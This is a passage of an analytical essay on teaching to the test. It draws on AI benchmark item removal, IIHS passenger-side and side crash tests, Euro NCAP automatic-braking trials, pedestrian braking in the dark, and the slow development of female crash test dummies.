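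In medicine, follow-up can settle a disputed diagnosis. Early multiple sclerosis is hard to diagnose, but the guidance for *QUADAS-2* suggests that about ten years of follow-up will show who had it. A study can use those later diagnoses to score the test only if it doesn't exclude doubtful patients at the start.

Other disputes are never resolved, and some questions have no single right answer because they leave out important information. The best response to a vague request may be to ask what the person meant. A benchmark that allows only one fixed answer per prompt has to exclude such requests, as AILuminate's developers did when they kept only prompts with a clear intent. A test that gives credit for a sensible clarifying question could include them, so whether a vague request is a valid item depends on the scoring rule.

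Developers can often repair an item instead of removing it, by adding missing detail to a description or deleting an unfair check. Repairs keep the mix of difficulty closer to the original. Some of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified failed only because the software didn't run properly on a laboratory's computers, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Anthropic later fixed the faults and used all 500.

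Developers who remove items can publish the score with and without them, or at least the largest difference the removal could make. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which Epoch can't run reliably. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Other testers had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so the real effect should be much smaller. GPT-5 Mini, which has a published result on all 500 problems, scores 59.9 percent with the 16 and 59.8 percent without them.

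## Do manufacturers improve only what is tested?

A developer can raise a benchmark score by removing items, but a car maker has to change the car to get a better crash rating. Those changes may also help in untested crashes, or they may use up money and engineering time needed to make the car safer in them. Economists have a simple model of when each happens.

### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

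*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, and that the best bonus for teaching basic skills may be zero even if a test measures those skills perfectly.

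A small version of their model fits a car maker. Let *e₁* be the company's effort on tested crashes and *e₂* its effort on untested ones. Each unit of effort earns a reward of *a* on tested crashes and *b* on untested ones. The second reward is rarely zero, because companies also care about lawsuits, reputation and what another country may test. The cost of the effort is

½(*e₁*² + *e₂*²) + *k* × *e₁* × *e₂*

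where *k* lies between −1 and 1. If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, as when a stronger door pillar helps in both kinds of crash.

The company adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. This gives *a* = *e₁* + *k* × *e₂* and *b* = *e₂* + *k* × *e₁*, and therefore

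*e₂* = (*b* − *k* × *a*) / (1 − *k*²)

The table shows what happens if *b* is 1 and a rating body raises the reward for tested crashes from 1 to 1.5.

| How the tasks interact | Effort on tested crashes | Effort on untested crashes |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| They don't interact (*k* = 0) | rises from 1 to 1.5 | stays at 1 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | rises from 2 to 2.67 | rises from 2 to 2.33 |

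Protection in untested crashes gets worse when it competes with protection in tested crashes for the same resources, and it improves when the same change helps in both. If neither affects the other, only protection in tested crashes improves, so a gap opens even though no one is less protected than before.

The reward for untested crashes, *b*, matters most when the tasks compete. If *b* were zero, a company with competing tasks would do nothing about untested crashes, while one whose tasks help each other would still improve protection in them as a by-product.

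### Seven cars crashed on the other side

In the small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with the outer quarter of its front. This resembles hitting a tree or pole and bypasses most of the structure that absorbs force in other frontal crashes. At first IIHS tested only the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but may not have a passenger. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

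IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the institute's passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good ratings. The comparison with the driver's side is close to a controlled experiment, because the model, barrier and speed stayed the same and only the driver's side had ever counted towards a rating. In the table, intrusion means how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

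| Model | Front structure looked the same on both sides | Intrusion compared with the driver's side | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Similar | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Almost identical | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Slightly more | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Substantially more | Acceptable |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Substantially more | Marginal |
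| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | 10 inches more | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | 13 inches more | Poor |

The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off, and the RAV4's door opened, which could allow a passenger to be thrown from the car. The cause in the RAV4 was visible once the bumper cover was removed. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* shows a photograph in which a link ties the end of the bumper to the main rail behind it on the driver's side but seems to be missing on the passenger's side.

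The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material or a few more millimetres of metal on the driver's side only. A buyer or a rating body would need a second crash test to discover such a change.

Only one of the seven cars earned a good rating, but that somewhat overstates the neglect. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags, not because its structure was weaker on one side. The small difference between the CR-V's two sides could be normal variation between tests. That leaves four cars with clearly weaker structures on the untested side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the technical paper on these tests, also gives intrusion as the main reason drivers and passengers fared differently.

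The seven cars were not a random sample either. For each car, IIHS used the first model year with the changes that earned it a good rating, according to The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016). Some were therefore older designs that manufacturers had modified for the test, and these are the cars most likely to have been changed on only one side. The experiment shows that some cars were changed this way, but not how common this was among all cars on sale.

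A second comparison makes it more likely that testing caused the difference. IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its older moderate overlap test, in which 40 percent of the front hits the barrier. Both performed about as well as they had on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that many models also undergo this test in countries where the driver sits on the right. Results on both sides therefore matter to a company that sells the same car worldwide, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. In the model's terms, *b* was high for the moderate overlap crash and low for the small overlap crash. The comparison is imperfect because a 40 percent overlap engages more of the main front structure, which may be similar on both sides regardless of testing.

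### A sensible repair that lasted for years

Manufacturers had a good reason to start with the driver's side, and IIHS had encouraged them to do so for the short term. Some had told the institute that they could improve more models sooner if they left the passenger's side for later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company can strengthen four front corners in a year and that a quarter of cars that crash have a front passenger. Strengthening the driver's side of four equally popular models would protect 4 people for every 2.5 protected by strengthening both sides of two models. The driver's side comes first whenever cars often carry no front passenger.

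The timing of new designs also matters. In Mays (2015), *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, an IIHS spokesman called one-sided reinforcement a short-term "Band-Aid approach" for cars whose next full redesign was some way off. Toyota gave a similar explanation after the 2016 results, saying that it had acted at once on the driver's side instead of waiting to re-engineer both, and that cars on its new platforms had improvements on both sides (Meier, 2016, *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*). The Tucson, the only one of the seven cars with a good result, was also the newest design.

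Extra protection takes time and money, and it adds weight. Porsche engineers told Jalopnik that they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne for the small overlap test. That may be unusually high, since *Structural Design Strategies for Improved Small Overlap Crashworthiness Performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that several combinations of design changes reduced intrusion with a "modest weight increase".

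Some difference between the sides is unavoidable. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the floor in front of the driver's feet, and the passenger gets a larger airbag. These differences can explain the small gaps in the CR-V and the Tucson but not, plausibly, the RAV4's 13-inch gap, especially as its maker acknowledged working on the driver's side first.

The "short term" defence is weak because the gap lasted for years, and as Mueller told The New York Times, "the short term doesn't last forever". The RAV4 got a poor driver-side rating in 2013 and a good one by 2015. Its poor passenger-side rating applies to all models from 2013 to 2018, according to IIHS, and the gap closed only with the redesigned 2019 model. Someone who bought a RAV4 in 2018, six years after the test began, got the stronger driver's side but the old passenger's side.

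The RAV4's history resembles the middle row of the table above, where effort on the untested task doesn't change. There is no sign that Toyota weakened the passenger's side to strengthen the driver's. But many drivers may have assumed that a good rating covered the person next to them, and they had no easy way to check. When Mays asked every major car maker in 2015 whether it had reinforced only one side, General Motors, Nissan and Ford did not respond, and Toyota called the information proprietary. Honda said it gave both sides the same protection, which the CR-V's results largely support.

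### What happened once the passenger's side counted

In June 2016 IIHS announced that it might start rating the passenger's side in 2017 and require the rating for one of its awards as early as 2018. It kept to that timetable, and a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award. The first official results, in IIHS's *On the right side* (2017), covered midsize cars, all with good driver-side ratings.

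| Passenger-side result | Seven small SUVs, June 2016 | 13 midsize cars, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 1 |
| Marginal | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | 1 | 0 |

All 13 cars had structures rated acceptable or better. The main weakness was now the airbags. In the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard. Some structural differences between the two sides remained. The Mazda 6 had 9 inches of intrusion at the lower door hinge on the passenger's side and 5 inches on the driver's.

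Mueller concluded that some manufacturers had been paying attention, because many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for this test and for another the government was considering. This is plausible for the airbags but less convincing for the structures, since most of the cars were 2017 models and engineers must have settled much of their design before June 2016. Manufacturers did have some earlier warning, because IIHS had told reporters a year earlier that it expected new designs to protect both sides equally. But midsize cars may also have been more symmetrical than small SUVs all along, and IIHS had not crash-tested their predecessors on the passenger's side.

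Comparing the two sets of results therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing the two sides of a single car. The results are still consistent with the broader pattern, in which companies improved passenger protection as soon as they had a reason to and a new design to put it in. A good rating for one model did not guarantee a good rating for another from the same company. Subaru's Outback earned a good passenger-side rating in 2017, while the Forester's marginal rating carried over to the 2018 model year.

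IIHS could have solved the problem without doubling the number of crashes by choosing which side to test at random. It already does this in its roof strength test, so manufacturers have to strengthen both sides. It considered the same approach for small overlap crashes but instead rates each side. The combined rating now equals the lower of the two, according to IIHS's *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid*, so a manufacturer gains nothing by improving only the better side. IIHS limits its costs by accepting video and data from manufacturers' crashes and auditing some of them, much as Euro NCAP does with the predictions in its grids.

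### A harder crash from the side

IIHS replaced its side crash test because the rating no longer helped people choose between cars. About one model in five earned a good rating when the test began in 2003, and nearly all did by 2021. Designing cars to do well on the test had saved lives. A 2011 study found that in left-side crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. But many people still died in side crashes, often at higher speeds than the test used.

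In the old test, a 3,300-pound barrier on wheels hit the side of the car at 31 mph. The new barrier weighs 4,200 pounds and travels at 37 mph, which gives it 82 percent more energy. Its front also deforms more like that of a real SUV or pickup. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports ratings for 20 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the old test. IIHS later rated midsize SUVs (*Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test*) and small cars (*Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test*, 2022).

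| Result in the new test | 20 small SUVs | 18 midsize SUVs | 11 small cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Marginal | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Poor | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Ratings for the 20 small SUVs ranged from good to poor, but there were fewer than 20 designs. Five pairs, such as the Chevrolet Equinox and GMC Terrain, have identical scores on every measure, and at least some of these pairs are the same car sold under two names.

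This scatter is weaker evidence that manufacturers design for the test than the passenger-side study is. A good rating shows that a car met a standard, but not by how much. If some cars had cleared the old standard easily and others only just, a harder test would separate them even if every company had tried its best to protect people in all side crashes. The new test is also more violent, and among the small cars, lower vehicles were at a disadvantage.

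The individual scores show more clearly than the overall ratings which kinds of protection carried over to the harder test. All 20 small SUVs kept a good score for the driver's head and neck injuries, so whatever protected the driver's head in the old test still worked in the new one. Scores for the driver's pelvis were much worse, with only six good and four poor. Only eight cars had a good score for structure, although all 20 had earned one in the old test.

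IIHS suspects that the new barrier's shape explains many of the chest and pelvis results. The barrier bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors and pushes the doors inwards, even if the pillar holds. Mueller had seen the fronts of real SUVs and pickups do this in research crashes. The likely remedy is stronger door beams and airbags that cover more of the body. If the old barrier strained the doors less than a real SUV does, manufacturers had little reason to strengthen the doors as much as the pillar. They may therefore have improved only what was tested, but IIHS hasn't shown that they made this choice.

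The Mazda CX-5 is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that manufacturers improve only what is tested, because it earned a good rating in the new test before any award depended on it. Mazda may have had some warning. *Comparison of Higher Severity Side Impact Tests of IIHS-Good-Rated Vehicles*, the IIHS research by Mueller, Arbelaez and colleagues behind the new test, had already described harder crashes with good-rated cars. Mazda's engineers may instead have left a larger margin than the old test required. But in 2016 the same model had more intrusion on its untested passenger's side, so no single account of Mazda's thinking fits even this one car's history.

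### Small changes on Euro NCAP's track

Reinforcing one side of a car requires adding or changing parts, but a company can tune an automatic brake to a test by changing software, which adds no weight and leaves no visible trace. While preparing its 2026 tests, Euro NCAP ran trials on four cars to examine how far automatic braking depends on the exact conditions of a test.

Palao and colleagues ran each car in two standard scenarios, a pedestrian crossing from the far side of the road and a stationary car straight ahead. They then ran each car in altered versions of these scenarios.

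| What they changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The surroundings | Speed bump, parked car, traffic cones, stopped car in the opposite direction |
| The pedestrian | High-visibility jacket, dark dress, legs that don't move, jogging on the spot, a companion |
| The view | A stationary cyclist who partly hides the pedestrian |
| The dummy car | Turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees |
| The tested car's path | Gentle weaving by about 20 or 40 centimetres |

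The weaving is small for ordinary driving, but even the gentler version is well over the 5 centimetres Euro NCAP normally allows on a straight approach.

For each car and each change, the researchers recorded whether performance got worse in none of the runs, fewer than half, more than half or all of them. Cones or a parked car made some of the cars perform worse, but the changes that had an effect varied from car to car. In Euro NCAP's wider research, changes to the other road user's speed, direction or starting position caused large drops in performance more often than changes to what the sensors detected.

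Most systems coped well when the researchers changed only the speeds and impact points. They did worse mainly when the car had less time to react, for example when a hidden pedestrian would have been hit a quarter of the way across the car's front. This is evidence against the crudest kind of tuning, in which a car brakes at the tested speeds but fails at the speeds in between.

The trials were exploratory, and Palao and colleagues present their results as qualitative. Four cars can't represent all the models on sale. The grades also record how often performance fell, not by how much, so a car that always stopped slightly later would get the same grade as one that always hit the pedestrian.

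### Tuned to the test, or just easily confused?

Euro NCAP's staff believe at least some of this was deliberate. Adriano Palao, the organisation's technical manager for driver assistance, told Auto Express that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests" and not in real situations. He said everyone in the industry knows the formula for five stars, but that other companies take "a consistent and thorough approach" and design for real roads.

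According to Smy, Euro NCAP's secretary general, van Ratingen, said that engineers whose job is to deliver five stars will optimise the car for five stars, and called this "the downside of Euro NCAP". A manufacturer could earn its points for one tested crash and not care about anything else.

These statements deserve some weight, because the staff have access to test data and engineers that outsiders don't. But neither statement names a company or gives results that distinguish the tuned systems from the others, and both help justify Euro NCAP's new, more expensive tests. The paper by Palao and colleagues concludes, more cautiously, that companies can optimise a system for a narrow set of conditions without making it equally reliable elsewhere. It does not show that a particular company did so on purpose.

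A car may brake late near roadside cones for another reason. Every automatic braking system has to balance missed pedestrians against false alarms, and a scene full of objects contains more things it could mistake for a person. Engineers may reasonably make the system wait for more certainty there. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, a study by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, including co-authors from Toyota and Volvo, lists this balance among the things to consider when tests become more realistic. It also acknowledges that performance in today's simplified tests may not match performance in traffic. So some people in the industry agree that there is a gap, whether or not anyone created it deliberately.

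Designing for the test can still be useful if the test resembles common crashes. In the German and Swedish data that Petersson and colleagues examined, a pedestrian walking straight across the car's path accounted for 52 to 69 percent of car-pedestrian crashes and 63 to 82 percent of the fatal ones. A system built around that scenario therefore addresses the most common kind of car-pedestrian crash. It may still handle some variations poorly, since in the German sample about 41 percent of these pedestrians came from behind something that blocked the view. Euro NCAP already tests some obstructed crossings, but with a fixed arrangement of parked cars.

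A better experiment could separate the effect of tuning to the test from the difficulty of the scenario. Testers would change a standard scenario while keeping the danger and the view the same, for example by moving the parked cars in an obstructed crossing without hiding the pedestrian for any longer. If a car then did worse, that would suggest its system had come to depend on the familiar layout. Comparing many cars would show whether all of them did worse, as expected if the new layout were harder after all, or only those from a few companies. The random track tests that Euro NCAP introduced in 2026 could provide some of this evidence if it publishes the results by model.

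## Do injuries in untested cases bring those cases into the test?

Changing a scenario on a track can expose a weakness in a car, but only crash records show how many people are hurt because of it. IIHS and NHTSA have studied such records for three cases that their tests left out or covered poorly: frontal crashes at the outer corner of the car, pedestrians on unlit roads, and women. A new test followed within months for one of these cases, but the United States still has no new test for another after more than a decade.

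### The outer corner of the car

IIHS had used its moderate overlap test since 1995. Almost every car eventually earned a good rating in it, so the institute looked at who was still getting hurt in good-rated cars. In its 2009 study, small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in a front seat. Moderate overlap crashes made up another 24 percent, according to Work Truck.

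These shares alone don't show that cars protected people worse in small overlap crashes. The kind of crash that IIHS already tested caused about as many serious injuries, and a type of crash can injure many people simply because it is common. The way people got hurt was the better argument for a new test. Claims Journal (2012) reported that in a small overlap crash, the front wheel can end up in the footwell and injure the driver's legs and feet.

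The first test results, in August 2012, confirmed the weakness. Of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

In a study described in Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*, 19 percent of the crashes were central impacts with trees, poles or posts. Neither IIHS nor the government rated cars on such impacts, and IIHS's frontal ratings still cover only offset crashes. One likely reason is that the car's structure kept the cabin largely intact in all but two of these impacts. The researchers traced many of the injuries to the restraints or to the occupants themselves, so a pole test might have done little to distinguish strong structures from weak ones.

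### What the 12 percent figure measures

IIHS published its estimate of the test's effect on deaths in 2023, 11 years after the first results. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, calculated for each rating

death risk = drivers killed / drivers involved in police-reported frontal crashes

They then used logistic regression, which separates the effects of several factors on the odds of an outcome, to account for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable cars and 5 percent for marginal ones, though the 5 percent figure could be due to chance.

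The sample includes all frontal crashes because federal databases lack the detail to identify small overlap ones. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), the effect in small overlap crashes is probably much larger. By a rough calculation, small overlap deaths would fall by 48 percent (0.12 / 0.25) if small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated cars and the new designs helped in no other crashes. The reduction would be smaller if the stronger structures also helped in other frontal crashes.

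The main doubt is whether the designs that earned good ratings caused the whole difference. Good-rated cars tend to be newer, and they may also have better airbags and seat belts. Teoh and Monfort don't list the car's age or crash speed among their factors. Automatic braking could bias the result the other way. It prevents some mild crashes, so newer cars' remaining crashes may be more severe on average. The estimates for good and acceptable cars are also nearly identical, so the study is better evidence for avoiding the lowest rating than for choosing good over acceptable.

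When the program started, about 10 percent of the vehicles IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40 percent earned a poor one. Now virtually all earn a good rating. But some problems lasted much longer than others. A four-door Jeep Wrangler first stayed upright in the driver-side test in March 2026, which IIHS's *News releases* describes as the end of a longstanding issue with the model.

### Pedestrians on unlit roads

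IIHS began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019, testing it only in daylight. Three years later it had enough crash data to check whether the technology worked on the road. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) examined models on which the system was optional, so cars with and without it were otherwise much alike.

Cicchino used two methods. One compared pedestrian crashes per insured car per year between cars with and without the system. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a kind of crash that the system can't affect. If owners of equipped cars drove less, both kinds would be rarer among them, so a drop only in pedestrian crashes is better evidence that the braking works.

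Overall, cars with pedestrian crash avoidance systems had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 percent fewer with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). The reductions differed greatly between lighting conditions. Streetsblog USA (2022) reports the results, which are based on more than 1,500 crashes.

| Lighting | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
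|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dark, with street lighting | −33% |
| Dark, without street lighting | No difference |

Unlit roads at night accounted for 34 percent of pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019. If the same percentages applied to fatal crashes, the system would prevent about 0.66 × 32.5, or 21 percent, of pedestrian deaths. That is a large benefit, but smaller than the headline figure suggests. The system may still have a small benefit in the dark, since only some of the crashes in the study happened there, but IIHS's research tests on a track also found that performance dropped substantially in the dark.

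On March 22, 2022, IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), asked NHTSA in their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions. Claims Journal (2022) reported that by mid-September, less than six months later, IIHS had published its first night-time ratings, in which 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit. NHTSA included night-time tests in Standard No. 127, the braking rule it now proposes to delay.

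The field study shows why IIHS added the night test, but it covered cars built before the test existed, so it can't show whether the test has made dark roads safer.

### When reflective clothing hides a person

The night-time ratings left out pedestrians in reflective clothing, a case that seems easier than the ordinary one. In trials that IIHS published in 2025, three 2023 models drove at 25 mph toward a dummy crossing a dark road. The dummy wore black clothes, reflective strips or a reflective jacket. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit it in more than four fifths of the runs, and tended to do worse when it wore reflective strips. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one run.

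Reflective strips lit by headlamps may break up the outline that the software has learned to recognise as a person. The Subaru's result suggests that manufacturers can fix this fault, but three cars are too few to show how common it is.

Crash records would probably not have revealed this problem, because police usually record whether the road was lit but not whether the pedestrian wore reflective strips. Road workers and emergency crews wear the strips so that drivers can see them, so a car that fails to detect them endangers people who have followed safety advice.

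### Are women at greater risk, or just in lighter cars?

Vogel (2026) acknowledges in *You Can't Learn A Lot from a Dummy* that men die in crashes at a much higher rate than women. Simple counts therefore suggest that men need more protection, but comparisons of men and women in similar crashes suggest otherwise. The table combines figures from NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) and an NHTSA announcement. "Moderate" injuries include many broken bones.

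| Outcome | Women's risk compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Moderate or worse injury, frontal crash | +46% |
| Moderate or worse injury, rollover | +55% |
| Moderate or worse leg or foot injury, frontal crash | +62% |
| Moderate or worse foot or ankle injury, frontal crash | +128% |
| Death, model years 1960–2009 | +18.3% |
| Death, model years 2010–2020 | +6.3% |
| Death, model years 2015–2020 | +2.9% |

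The agency ran 150 statistical models for different injuries and crash types, and women had a significantly higher risk in 39 of them (26 percent). Chance alone would produce about four. But most of the differences were not significant for serious injuries or for side and rear crashes.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from women's bodies rather than the vehicles they drive. In 2021, IIHS researchers argued that vehicle choice explains a good part of it. Men in their data drove pickups far more often than women did. When one vehicle hit the side or rear of another, men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is usually safer.

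Weight matters because two colliding vehicles push on each other with equal force, which slows the lighter one more abruptly. If they stay together after a head-on crash,

change in the car's speed = closing speed × pickup's mass / combined mass

When a 1,500 kg car and a 2,250 kg pickup collide at a closing speed of 100 km/h, the car's speed changes by 60 km/h and the pickup's by only 40 km/h. A study that doesn't account for this difference may attribute a woman's injury to her body when her car's low weight caused it.

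When IIHS compared men and women in similar vehicles and crashes, much of the gap in serious injuries disappeared. Women still suffered more moderate injuries, especially to the legs, which agrees with NHTSA's later results. If light cars explained the whole gap, making pickups less dangerous to the cars they hit would help women more than a new dummy would. But for leg injuries, at least, the evidence supports looking at how women's bodies respond.

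Height doesn't seem to explain the gap either. NHTSA found no significant link between height and risk for 86 percent of the injuries it studied. This raises doubts about the current American approach, which represents women mainly with a smaller dummy.

The gap in deaths between men and women fell from 18.3 to 6.3 percent without a new dummy, which complicates the case for one. NHTSA credits newer belts and airbags. But shattered ankles are rarely fatal, so death figures are a poor guide to the injuries where men and women differ most.

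### A dummy scaled down from a man

NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a small female dummy for frontal crashes to US regulations. At 4 feet 11 inches and 108 pounds, it is about the size of a fifth-percentile woman, so roughly 95 percent of women are larger. Its designers worked mainly from scaled male data more than 35 years ago, according to NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview*. Vogel points out that NHTSA's ratings put a female dummy in the driver's seat only in the side pole test.

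NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) explains that the agency uses an average man and a small woman as "bookends". This is reasonable if people between those sizes also respond in between. But a larger woman isn't simply between the two, because her pelvis, ribs and neck differ from those of a man of the same height.

An experiment on whiplash, a soft tissue injury to the neck, gives some evidence that test results for one sex can't stand in for results for the other. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, compared dummies of an average woman and an average man at 16 km/h in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, which had both protected men and women differently in real crashes. The dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that results for one sex are inadequate for predicting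 the other's response. Because of the choice of seats, the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a test with only a male dummy can miss a real difference.

### Ten years from prototype to drawings

NHTSA's new small female dummy, the THOR-05F, has a shape and crash response based on female bodies and three times as many sensors as the old one, but it is still the size of a very small woman. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. The agency then spent four years evaluating them, two years improving the chest, and another year or so repeating the evaluation. It released the specifications in November 2025.

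The redesign had a good technical reason. The dummy's first version survived six full crashes in the front seats, but rear-seat tests at 56 km/h damaged parts of its chest, broke sensors and lost data. The redesigned dummy survived the same conditions, and more than 570 further tests raised no concerns about consistency between dummies or laboratories. Without that work, a manufacturer could have blamed a bad rating on a faulty dummy.

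But the published drawings aren't enough to produce a rating. NHTSA's 2026 progress report lists injury criteria and seating procedures among the documents still in preparation. Injury criteria convert a reading, such as the force on an ankle, into a probability of injury, so the dummy's readings can't be converted into a star rating without them. The agency also plans more crash tests with the improved dummy in different cars. The US Department of Transportation says it will consider using the dummy in its tests only after publishing a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that use in new-car testing was not expected until 2027 or 2028.

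In October 2026 the group Women Drive Too wrote to NHTSA asking it to move faster, according to Targeted News Service. Cost is another obstacle. A single dummy costs more than $1 million, according to *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming*.

NHTSA hasn't finished adopting the new average male dummy either, so neglect of women can't fully explain the delay. The agency proposed the male dummy in September 2023, and Humanetics expected a final rule in November 2024. Targeted News Service reports that in late 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation was still asking the agency to drop a "burdensome" face impact test from the specifications. Euro NCAP has used a version of this dummy in its offset crash test since 2020.

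Even correcting a fault in a test already in use can take years. The chest jackets on the old small female dummy differed from the official specifications. Manufacturers asked for a correction in February 2014, and NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* made it in January 2025.

### More bodies without more wrecked cars

Euro NCAP began to vary body size and crash speed in 2026 without waiting for a new dummy. It has tested a small female driver since 2015, but *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection*, by its staff and partners, describes a much wider set of combinations. Euro NCAP limits the cost by testing some combinations on a sled, a moving platform that reproduces crash forces on a seat and its restraints without destroying a whole car.

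| Frontal test in 2026 | Speed | Driver | Front passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset crash of a whole car | 50 km/h | Average man | Small woman |
| Full-width crash of a whole car | 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man |
| First sled test | 50 km/h | Average man | Large man |
| Second sled test | 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman |

Three computer simulations add combinations such as an average man driving with a small woman beside him at 35 km/h. The simulations count only if the manufacturer's model matches the results of sled tests. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, say the aim is to encourage belts and airbags that adapt to different people. The sled tests and simulations together are worth 10 of the 40 points for frontal impact.

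The protocol includes the slower crash because many injuries happen at fairly low speeds, particularly to older people, who are about twice as likely to be injured as younger people. A belt stiff enough for a large man in a violent crash can press too hard on a small or frail person in a mild one, but a fast test with one average dummy would still favor that belt.

Euro NCAP has also accounted for age by lowering an injury limit instead of changing a dummy. In tests at 35 and 50 km/h, a car now scores no points for the small female dummy's chest if the ribs are compressed by 34 millimetres or more. Until 2023 the limit was 42 millimetres. Even at the new limit, a 65-year-old has about a 50 percent risk of a serious chest injury.

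The 2026 frontal tests still do not represent an average woman. Euro NCAP plans to add one in 2029 using human body models, which simulate bones and tissue instead of a dummy's metal and rubber. It will also consider the new American dummy and an average female dummy for rear impacts. Simulation makes it cheaper to add these cases, but manufacturers perform the sled tests and supply the models.

### Why the delays differ

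The table uses the first strong injury evidence described above as the starting point.

| | Small overlap | Pedestrians on unlit roads | Women (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings without the case began | 1995 | 2019 | 1978 |
| Injury evidence | 2009 | February 2022 | 2013 |
| New test | August 2012 | By September 2022 | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest |
| Delay after the evidence | About 3 years | About 7 months | At least 14 years |
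| Main expense | Stronger car structures | Better sensors and software | A new dummy and the research behind it |

The third column measures the wait for a dummy designed largely from female data, since NHTSA already used the scaled-down dummy. The count starts with a 2013 NHTSA study that found women had a 17 percent higher risk of death than men in similar crashes. The study didn't start the process, because NHTSA had already been working on advanced dummies for years.

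The size of the harm doesn't explain the order in which these cases entered the tests. IIHS needed little new equipment to test in the dark and could make the decision itself. The small overlap test needed a new barrier and a new scoring method, but it could use an existing dummy. A dummy based on women's bodies required tests on donated bodies to learn how much force women's bones and organs can bear, and then a federal rule. IIHS also acted on its own research, whereas a congressional committee had to tell NHTSA to report on its progress and called the agency's update of the ratings "long overdue".

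### Why crash records miss a harm for years

Crash records are most useful when they identify the untested condition. Police note the lighting, so Cicchino could separate crashes on lit roads from those on unlit ones. National data still don't identify small overlap crashes, so IIHS had to study individual cases to learn what was injuring people. In medicine, faults in pulse oximeters became visible because hospitals kept blood results, and faults in hip implants because surgeons recorded repeat operations.

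Even good records need many deaths before a difference stands out from chance. For two equally large groups of drivers, a rough minimum for each group is

deaths needed = 2 × (1.96 / ln(1 − *r*))²

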